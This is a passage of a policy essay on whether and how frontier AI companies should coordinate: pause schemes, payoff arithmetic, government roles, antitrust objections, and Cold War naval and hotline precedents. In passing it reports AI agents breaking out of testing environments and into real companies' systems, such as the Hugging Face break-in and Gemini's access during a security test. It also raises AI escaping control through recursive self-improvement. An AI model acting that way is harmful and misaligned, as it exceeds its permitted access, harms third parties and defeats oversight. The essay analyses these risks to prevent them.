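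At their most ambitious, the talks could produce **terms for a joint pause**. Anthropic, which offered to pause if its rivals verifiably did, added in a statement quoted by Felstead that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Companies will find these terms easier to settle before anything has gone wrong, because while nobody knows whose model will fail a test first, each has some reason to want rules that are fair to the company that fails. Once a particular model is under suspicion, everybody knows whom a strict rule would hurt. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without groundwork laid in advance, the companies will either fail to coordinate or have to use "much worse mechanisms".

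### A scheme for coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have worked out what such terms might look like. Felstead calls theirs the most developed proposal for a pause. It works like this:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause work on similar models.
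4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the danger.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that everyone knew beforehand.

A company's new model might fail because it can reliably break out of a locked testing environment. A developer that stops alone loses ground to rivals whose models may be about to acquire the same skill. Under the scheme, rivals also stop work on similar models, so the developer loses much less by admitting the failure. They can keep working on other models. The companies would need to agree in advance on what "similar" means, because a rival will be tempted to say that its model is different.

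In the *voluntary* version, each company decides whether to pause, and only public pressure pushes it to do so. Companies could adopt this version immediately if they had a way to tell each other about failures. But a company that learns of a rival's failure might see a chance to overtake, and in the harsher example, where a lone racer gets 12, it would take that chance. The company whose model failed might expect this and keep the failure secret.

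In the *contractual* version, the companies formally promise each other to pause when the conditions arise. This can succeed where talk fails because a contract can change the payoffs. Suppose that breaking it lowers a company's payoff by 3, through lost money or reputation. A lone racer then gets 9 instead of 12, and two racers get 1 each instead of 4. Care is now the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will be careful exceeds one half. Without the penalty, no amount of trust would make it so. The penalty works only if someone can detect a breach, and the contract's binding promises also make this the riskiest version under antitrust law.

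In the *auditor-run* version, each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This answers Anthropic's question about who adjudicates. A company that tests its own models has a reason to choose easy tests, since a strict one could delay its work by months. Having one auditor apply the same tests to everybody removes that incentive. Rivals would not have to show each other their models, but they would have to trust the auditor, and they would still have to agree on whom to hire and what the tests should be.

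Regular meetings between the heads would help with all three versions. Under the voluntary scheme, most of the trust would have to come from the meetings. The two formal schemes could run day to day without the heads, but the heads would be needed to negotiate the contracts and handle unforeseen cases.

### Why one summit is not enough

A single summit could produce a promise, but the heads would leave without knowing when they would next have to answer for it. Repetition changes the calculation even in the harsh example, if the companies face the same choice again and again and each stays careful only as long as the other does. A company that races gains 2 in the first round, getting 12 instead of 10, but loses 6 in every later round, getting 4 instead of 10. If it cares about later rounds as much as the present one, it comes out ahead by racing only if the chance that each round is followed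 by another is below one in four.

The companies face these rounds whether or not their heads meet, since they have to keep deciding how to train and release their models. A schedule of meetings adds dates on which each head can ask the others whether they did what they said they would last time. This assumes that cheating comes to light before too long. Players of the board game Diplomacy are in a similar position. They can promise each other anything between moves, and no rule makes them keep their word, but they have to negotiate again next turn with people who remember.

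A schedule also lets the companies start small. Askell and colleagues recommend increasing openness in steps, because this leaves less to gain from cheating at any one step. Two heads might each describe one near-miss at their first meeting, compare danger thresholds at the third, and discuss the terms of a pause only after that. Each time one side keeps a promise, the other has more reason to take a slightly larger risk. Distrust can build up in the same way, which is why they see value in some forgiveness. What looks like a broken promise may be a misunderstanding, and if the heads are due to meet in two weeks, one of them can ask about it before retaliating.

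The rapid progress of AI is another reason to meet often. METR, which evaluates AI models, has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months, according to Felstead. At that rate, if the heads met once a year, models could handle tasks about eight times as long at each meeting as at the last, and the thresholds and pause terms set the year before would be out of date.

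The same speed could undermine the argument from repetition. A company that could soon gain an irreversible lead might not care what its rivals thought of it afterwards. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once, with weaker reasons to cooperate. If a catastrophe comes within six to twelve months, as Amodei fears, quarterly talks would give the heads only two to four meetings in that time, and monthly talks would give them six to twelve.

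## The case for talks under public authority

A company head who expects to gain a permanent lead may stop caring about rivals' goodwill, but would still have to consider a regulator that could fine the company or block its product. This is the main reason to bring a government into the talks, and some of the people the government would restrain accept this argument.

### What Amodei asks of government

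In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. One was the Hugging Face break-in, and the other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*, and Amodei fears it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from how today's models misbehave, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

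His plan has three steps, all involving governments. The first is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted on its own and which he wants governments to require of the other companies. In the second, which he calls "democratic coordination", frontier AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

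Talks between company heads belong to the second step, which would raise the legal difficulties that Amodei concedes. At the least, the government would have to make clear that it will not sue the companies for holding the talks. It could also mediate by calling the heads together, chairing the discussion and pressing them to compromise.

The law is only one reason the companies might not manage alone. Amodei also blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom", and even if three or four companies were bound by a limit, a fifth that stayed out would take the lead. Meta might well stay out. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, compared private coordination to the cartel of oil-exporting countries and wrote that Zuckerberg "certainly wants no part of one".

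Amodei adds that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that pacing would leave more time for public debate. A private deal could provide that time, but the public would have had no say in the deal.

In September, Amodei had wanted government support for limits that the companies would work out among themselves. By November he wanted pacing written into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the second step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, and outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself.

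### What the employees asked for

Amodei's essay links its key phrase to "Pacing the Frontier", the statement employees of the leading companies signed in July. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief counted over 1,100 signatures, slightly fewer than *Fortune* did. Other senior signatories were Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines.

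According to the statement, leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, capabilities might improve faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The statement says neither companies nor countries can slow down alone. The signatories therefore wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop both technical and governance tools.

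The employees' request is narrow. They did not ask the company heads to meet, or the government to slow anything down yet. But the request explains why they addressed Washington instead of their own bosses. If countries are trapped in the race as well as companies, a deal among American chief executives cannot end it. And a government that decided on a slowdown would need a way to measure how fast a company was advancing and to check whether it had slowed down.

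The statement was also easy to sign because it was narrow. Meta's chief scientist signed it in July, and by September the company's chief executive wanted no part in an "AI OPEC". These positions are compatible, since one can support creating a way to slow AI development without agreeing on who should use it.

### Three plans for a referee

Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had all published regulatory plans by mid-July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) matches each plan to an existing institution. Amodei's model is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Hassabis's is FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. Altman's is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

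| | Who would test models? | Who could block them? | What contact would companies have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises | The federal government, from the first day | None required |
| Hassabis | A standards body that the industry funds and the federal government oversees | Nobody at first, since reviews would be voluntary; later, perhaps, the body could control access to the market | Probably regular, through the body |
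| Altman | A US-led international forum would certify companies, countries and safety standards | Forum members could withhold access to frontier models and markets | Probably some, alongside governments |

The last column is partly guesswork, because none of the plans is mainly about contact between companies. Amodei's plan is the most detailed on testing. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory outside tests for every model above a certain threshold of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly, but none of these measures would require them to talk to one another.

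By the summer, OpenAI was asking for both an international forum and federal rules in the United States. It published a separate blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, one day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

All three plans focus largely on the public release of models, the same weakness that Altman later saw in older safety policies. The power to block releases would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, and it would not slow recursive self-improvement inside a company.

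Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out another problem with checks before release. Companies are so keen to launch quickly that a pre-release test or government approval "could easily turn out to be rushed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Toner would rather have someone assess the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. Quarterly assessments by outsiders would suit regular talks well, because the heads would have new findings to discuss each time and nobody would have to explain why they had asked for a meeting.

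### Government as host

A government can host the talks, license them, or pass rules that make a private agreement unnecessary. Hosting is the easiest option, in which officials send the invitations, choose the subject and attend.

A government host can bring in people who would refuse a rival's invitation. Twelve days after Hoffman reported that Zuckerberg did not want to join an AI cartel, Zuckerberg signed the accord at the White House alongside Amodei, Musk and Pichai. Officials who attend can also testify later that nobody discussed prices.

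But the host decides who comes and what they talk about. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 4 August the White House convened OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to settle a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models. The June executive order had already invited developers to give the government access to their models 30 days before release (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). The White House did not plan to publish the new framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. They had reason to be, since their largest competitors had helped settle a framework they could not read.

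The September meeting had a different drawback. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A guest who wants a slower pace can say so, but doing so is awkward when the president is the host.

### Government as licensor

The companies could instead arrange their own talks, with the government telling them what they may lawfully discuss. The antitrust authorities could publish guidance or approve a particular plan in advance, or Congress could pass an exemption. Anthropic has asked regulators for such guidance. A contributor to Lawfare argued in March that uncertainty about antitrust law, real or perceived, discourages safety cooperation between frontier companies. If so, a clear statement from the authorities would help even if the talks were already legal.

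A licence would make little difference to the more modest proposals, such as the emergency line. But without one, a company's lawyers might well refuse to let the chief executive attend talks on a joint limit on new models.

Licensing uses the companies' knowledge, which officials mostly lack, and still lets the public set conditions. The government could restrict the agenda to safety, require minutes, send an observer and make the permission expire after a year unless renewed. These conditions would partly address Aidan Gomez's complaint about a few powerful labs setting limits for everybody.

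A licence to hold talks would still give the largest companies a privilege that others lack, and they might lobby to keep it long after the danger had changed. Companies would also be free not to attend, and if Zuckerberg does not want a pact, making one legal will not change his mind.

### Government as rule-maker

Binding rules apply whether or not companies are willing to follow them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Without that backing, a company can ignore even a damning report from an evaluator.

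A little arithmetic shows how much a penalty can do. Take again the harsher of the two invented examples, where a lone racer gets 12 and a private contract still left each company needing some trust in its rival. Now suppose that a law fines any company that races an amount *F*. Against a careful rival, racing brings 12 − *F* and care brings 10. Against a reckless one, racing brings 4 − *F* and care brings 0. Care is the better choice in both cases if

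10 > 12 − *F* and 0 > 4 − *F*,

which is true whenever *F* is more than 4. The company's head then does not have to trust anybody. Even a head who is certain that the rival will race does better by being careful and letting the rival pay the fine. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that race, the fine has to be more than 8.

In this sense a law can replace a private agreement, and it protects the heads from suspicion that they are dividing up a market. It cannot replace urgent contact between companies, such as a warning to Google's engineers that another company's agents have escaped its control, so the emergency line would be worth having under any legal regime.

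Regulators can also write bad rules. Amodei concedes in the June essay that they often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs well, and that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. For those reasons, Anthropic had until then mostly supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results.

David Sacks has a less charitable explanation for Amodei's conversion to stricter rules. He accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, using fear of AI to win rules that Anthropic can easily obey and smaller rivals cannot, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). (The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences, known for its bureaucracy.) *Fortune* replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, which is true but does not quite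 answer Sacks, because an industry can thrive while its small firms disappear. The threshold in Amodei's plan is a better answer, because a start-up that trains modest models would fall below it and be exempt from testing. A start-up that hoped to reach the frontier would still face the full cost.

### If the government is slow, partisan or in a hurry

Amodei himself raises the objection that policymakers are slow, likening them to Treebeard, the walking, talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act. At the doubling rate METR has measured, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow 64-fold in two years.

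This objection is strong against waiting for a law but weak against the other two roles. The White House can host a meeting within days, and antitrust authorities can publish guidance without a vote in Congress. Amodei says his steps need not happen strictly in order, so the companies could talk under a temporary licence while Congress debates permanent rules.

Partisanship is a harder problem. Anthropic clashed with the government in June over its Fable and Mythos models, so Amodei has reason to worry about what officials might do with a power to block releases. His plan limits that power to the four named dangers, ties it to an outside assessment and calls for protections against political favouritism. These measures would help, but the government would still either run the tests or choose who is qualified to run them.

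He has since added two safeguards that would let state legislatures and juries act if a federal regulator does too little. He argues that any federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz usually finds Anthropic's standards far too low but strongly agrees on both points (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passages at length).

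The most serious worry is that the government wants AI development to move fast. The White House says that it works "hand-in-hand with American industry", and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that Trump also backed more data centres on the day of the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Legal force would make the audits and board committees compulsory, but it would not slow the companies down, because the accord has no clause on pacing.

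*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a different public authority, a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. It might well judge an acceptable level of risk more fairly than either the companies or a president who wants to win a race. But it could not fine Meta or order OpenAI to stop a training run, so governments would have to enforce its decisions, including the governments it was meant to be independent of.

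Supporters of public authority therefore cannot promise that the present administration would impose a slower pace, but they can reasonably ask it for something smaller. In November Amodei applauded the White House for establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An administration willing to set up a hotline with China could ask the six companies that signed its accord to set one up among themselves.

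## The case against private talks

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's first essay appeared, Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson is one of the officials who could help give the companies legal protection. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and, since October, has also helped lead the White House task force on AI.

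Other critics include a competitor of the big companies, opponents of monopoly, an investor who wants America to win the AI race, and two writers who expect the race to kill everyone. They disagree about how dangerous AI is and do not all object to the same thing. Most of their arguments count against a joint slowdown, but far fewer count against the company heads simply talking to each other.

### Collusion in the name of safety

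Ferguson was suspicious because the companies were asking for new regulations and an exemption at the same time. New regulations can make it more expensive to start a rival company, and an exemption would let the established companies compete less with one another. He said they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but the administration has since made a similar charge, calling the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a profitable company from competitors.

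An invented example shows why a regulator might worry. Suppose two leading companies each spend $20 billion a year developing models, half of it just to keep up with the other. If they agree to halve their spending, neither falls behind and each saves $10 billion. Customers wait longer for better models, and neither company has to cut its prices to match a rival's new product. Companies with no fear of AI might want this deal, so their willingness to slow down together doesn't prove that they are worried about safety.

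Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, calls the arrangement a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's essay, he offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on capital. It gave official status to three rating firms, which were paid by the companies they rated, and never published criteria for other firms to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. They went on to give their top rating to securities built on risky mortgages, and Gomez says this nearly brought down the world economy. His other precedent is the exemption from European competition law that carmakers lobbied for in 1985. They argued that modern cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them.

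The rating firms are a good warning about the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would set up the body that certifies their auditors, and an auditor who hopes for more work from OpenAI has a reason to be lenient. The carmakers are a weaker comparison, because their exemption covered deals between a manufacturer and its dealers, not contact between manufacturers. Neither precedent involves competitors warning each other about a danger.

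Gomez has a commercial interest in the matter. Cohere sells itself as a "sovereign" alternative for customers who don't want to depend on American AI providers, and it saw a "huge" amount of new interest when the US government blocked Anthropic's latest models in June (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). He also doesn't object to every closed meeting. He attended the G7 lunch that month and was pleased to find the leaders and AI executives in agreement (French Tech Journal, *AI Pioneer Aidan Gomez Warns Democracies Are Losing the AI Race*). He accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over who writes them. He might well accept regular safety talks that included Cohere.

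A post on X written from Anthropic's side, archived by The Code, replies that the company tries to slow the leaders and spare their smaller competitors. Anthropic supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law that exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million. Its preferred form of pacing would limit only the best models and let other companies keep catching up. In the invented example, the two leaders would still save their $10 billion, but a third company could use the time to draw level, so the limits would be a poor way to protect their lead. Once it caught up, however, the third company would have to obey limits that its two rivals had negotiated.

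The companies and their critics also describe the request differently. Law360 writes of a "broad exemption" that would let companies pursue a coordinated slowdown. But according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Amodei asked the government to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would mostly let companies talk, rather than make agreements. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that is narrower than a licence to slow down. It would protect AI companies that share information about threats, and its sponsors say the ban on price-fixing would stay intact.

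Some contact between companies may need no new law. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes give companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may still deter companies.

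Companies can also do harm by not sharing warnings. Mills reports that Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini models had accessed three real companies' systems during a security test in May. In July OpenAI's agents did much the same. A private warning from Google in May might have led OpenAI to check its own testing environment in time, and Google could have given one without mentioning prices, customers or release dates.

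### Deciding for everyone else

Even honest talks would let a few executives decide how much risk everybody else bears. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects to a handful of executives and officials making such decisions in "backroom meetings" with no political accountability. Altman had recently said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

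People who want slower AI development can also make this objection. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place. A private agreement to pause might give most Americans roughly what they want. But the companies could also end the pause privately, and voters would have no say in either decision.

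Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, made a similar argument about the White House accord, under which the companies police themselves. She called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Her criticism shows that a president's presence does not put the companies' private promises under public control.

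Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies are trying to escape laws that already apply to them. She writes that they announce they are on track to build "illegally dangerous products" and then ask for a regulator of their own, a federal law that overrides state laws, and immunity from the laws against collusion. Amodei's proposals in his November essay partly address this, since he wants to leave states free to go further in most areas and let people sue companies for careless harm. Her point about collusion still applies to a joint slowdown, but it has little force against two companies that exchange a warning without asking for immunity.

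Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they are more willing to let the companies talk. They see properly structured private talks as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Their position is closer to Altman's than their language suggests, because he also says the companies can begin without an exemption. They disagree about what comes next, since a stopgap should not grow into a permanent private regulator.

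Some fairly simple rules would address many of the complaints about secrecy and exclusion. The companies could publish the agenda and a summary of each meeting, and they could give smaller developers a seat. A lawyer in the room could stop any discussion of prices or release dates. The companies would have to keep warnings about security holes secret until engineers had fixed the holes, because an immediate announcement would help attackers. They could publish the warnings afterwards.

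Such rules would not satisfy Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. They want a worldwide halt. In its online supplement, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they advise policymakers who are convinced of the danger not to give the heads of AI companies "any sway".

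One reason Yudkowsky and Soares give against private talks is that the heads have less power than they seem to. If Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft, its big investor, would oppose him and might replace him. If he succeeded, another company would build the dangerous system instead. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the executives are honest enough to make deals with. In their view, a plan that fails if Altman says no "is no plan at all". They would rather governments consulted experts on chips, data centres and monitoring foreign countries' compliance.

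If policymakers do need a company head's help, Yudkowsky and Soares tentatively recommend Hassabis as the "least bad option", because he is the only one they have seen consistently keep his word. Hassabis has since stopped running DeepMind day to day, so he probably can no longer make commitments on Google's behalf.

Their advice is for governments and is mainly about who should have a veto. An emergency line between Anthropic and OpenAI would give neither company a veto over any law. The heads can also take useful steps far short of closing their companies. Altman, for instance, paused model training after the Hugging Face break-in and kept his job. The charge of dishonesty is harder to answer. It is a good reason to doubt a private promise to slow down, but a weaker reason to ignore a warning that engineers can check themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares could also reasonably fear that politicians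 would use friendly meetings as an excuse to delay a law, even if everything the heads told each other was true.

### Slowing down while China does not

On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and still chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, makes the same argument about China and also challenges the companies.

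In a post, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He accused them of wanting the government to suspend antitrust law so they could "form a cartel". He also told them to drop their demand for official approval of models, which would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the post. Berkowitz reports that Sacks would attribute the companies' appeals to regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop" if they did not slow down voluntarily. Sacks has also called the two companies a duopoly and said that making safe products is a basic duty that earns them no exemptions, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*.

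The dare is clever because a company that gives up revenue to slow down alone is more believable than one that will slow down only if its rivals do. But honest companies could fail this test too. As the milder of the earlier invented examples showed, a head who sincerely wants a slowdown will still race if the rival seems too likely to race. Lawfare adds that each company may think it should keep going because it believes it is more careful than its competitors. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted the dare, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could carry on.

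Sacks also tells the two companies to "agree", but agreeing is what puts competitors at legal risk. Within days of his post, four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI, and they built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Sacks is right that liability gives companies a reason to be careful without any talks. If agents break into a company like Hugging Face, the victim can sue, and a large enough award would make the next test safer. Constantin reports that from 9 December the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims won't have to prove carelessness. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no court can collect more than a company owns. Liability would do much less to deter companies from taking a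 small risk of a catastrophe that cost many times what OpenAI is worth.

Amodei concedes much of the argument about China. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian countries, and that Chinese projects will pull ahead if they slow by more. With a six-month lead, for example, American companies could delay by up to six months, but they could use that time only once. A company that used the whole lead on one dangerous model would have no time left when the next one failed its tests. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Washington to discuss pacing with Beijing, starting with an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.

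These are weak arguments against American companies talking to each other. If Google warns OpenAI about a faulty testing environment, America loses no time to China. The warning might even save time, since OpenAI had to pause training after the July break-in. Bessent's objection applies to a pause, and it would apply just as much if Congress ordered one.

### What divides the three views

Altman, Amodei and many of their critics could probably accept the same emergency telephone line. Their larger disagreement comes down to five questions:

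1. **Does talking lower the danger?** People who favour direct talks think that companies race partly out of fear of each other, which frank contact could reduce. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the heads are too weak and too untrustworthy for their conversations to matter much.
2. **Is it lawful?** Altman says that safety work can start without an exemption, and Amodei wants government support for coordination on pace. In U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the business lobby was still asking in November whether a coordinated slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.
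3. **What can rivals share?** A warning has to be detailed enough for another company's engineers to act on. The more detail it contains, the more it may reveal about how a company builds its models.
4. **Can anyone check the promises?** Embedded evaluators are the companies' main answer so far. Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, one of the best-known evaluators, and Gomez's rating firms show what can happen when the companies under examination pay the examiners.
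5. **Who has to take part?** Four or five American companies might be enough for an emergency line. A slowdown would also need any company that could overtake them, and if Bessent is right, it would need China.

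## Whether talk lowers danger: official channels between nuclear rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union kept several standing channels open during the Cold War, and some still operate. They are probably the best available test of whether talking makes dangerous rivals safer. The most famous, the hotline between the heads of government, was less useful than commonly believed. The evidence is better for a lesser-known yearly meeting of naval officers.

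### Slow messages and the hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had no quick way to write to each other. On 26 October Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long letter suggesting a way out. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate it and telegraph it in sections, the last of which reached Washington about half a day after the embassy received the letter. By the time Kennedy could answer, a second, tougher letter had arrived. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, he had his reply read out on Moscow radio to save time.

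*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct link to 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested it to American officials. Both governments made formal proposals in 1962, but negotiations stalled until the crisis showed how badly they needed a link. They signed an agreement eight months later, in June 1963.

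The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, machines that type out text sent over a wire. The negotiators rejected a telephone because a leader might speak in anger or an interpreter might make a mistake, whereas writing gave both sides time to think. Each side wrote in its own language. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required each government to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. A radio circuit backed up the cable. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature.

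President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first used the hotline in earnest in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan in the Six-Day War. Simon and Simon count 19 messages between them from 5 to 10 June. Of the 11 known episodes of hotline use during the Cold War, this is the only one whose messages are readily available to scholars.

The line worked best on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and said that American aircraft were flying there only to investigate. Kosygin had not heard of the attack, and he passed the information to Egypt. Without the message, Soviet or Egyptian commanders might have thought that the Americans were joining the war. The Soviets could check what Johnson told them, just as an AI company could check a rival's warning about a faulty testing environment.

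Johnson also used the line to complain about Soviet press reports that American planes were fighting for Israel. American diplomats had already complained, with little effect. After Johnson's message, Soviet officials asked the crews of their own ships in the Mediterranean, who had seen no such thing, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet media. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the inquiry had found, so American diplomats kept rebutting the charge.

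Other parts of the record are much less encouraging. Neither leader used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped to prevent it. On 10 June Kosygin used it to threaten Soviet action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. Johnson's side replied calmly, the two men exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and the fighting ended. Simon and Simon mainly credit level-headed American officials, and judge the hotline a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis. It was still faster than the other channels. That same day a Soviet intelligence officer had lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the leaders had already exchanged their messages.

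Two weeks later Johnson suggested that he and Kosygin meet every year. Kosygin declined, saying that Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk. Neither side used it again for four years. Company heads, too, could easily treat an emergency number as a reason not to hold regular meetings.

### A yearly meeting between navies

Through the 1960s, American and Soviet warships played what Admiral Elmo Zumwalt called "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". Crews aimed weapons and blinding searchlights at each other's ships and steered across their paths. In May 1967 two Soviet destroyers collided with the American destroyer USS *Walker* on consecutive days. Gerald Ford, then a leader in Congress, proposed that the United States consider letting its navy fire when challenged like this, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and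 Cooperation* (1996). A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea while flying low near an American aircraft carrier.

The United States proposed talks to the Soviet Union in April 1968, and the two governments signed the **Incidents at Sea Agreement** in May 1972. Commanders must keep clear of each other's ships and may not simulate attacks on them. Each side gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement doesn't limit the number of ships or where on the high seas they may sail. Complaints go through naval officers posted to each other's capitals, known as naval attachés, instead of through diplomats. Delegations from the two navies meet once a year to review what has happened since the last meeting.

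Vice Admiral Blackie Weinel led the American side at the first review, in Washington in May 1973. He told his delegation to show no interest in secrets, listen as much as they talked, and "admit to yourselves that the Russians could be right" (Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*). The meeting led to a protocol that extended protection to merchant ships.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the U.S.-Soviet agreement. Pedrozo takes these round figures from another author and does not say what counted as an incident. Changes in particular practices are easier to trace. John Lehman, the American navy secretary, told reporters in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at an annual meeting, "those practices stopped". In return, the Americans changed how their aircraft approached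 Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

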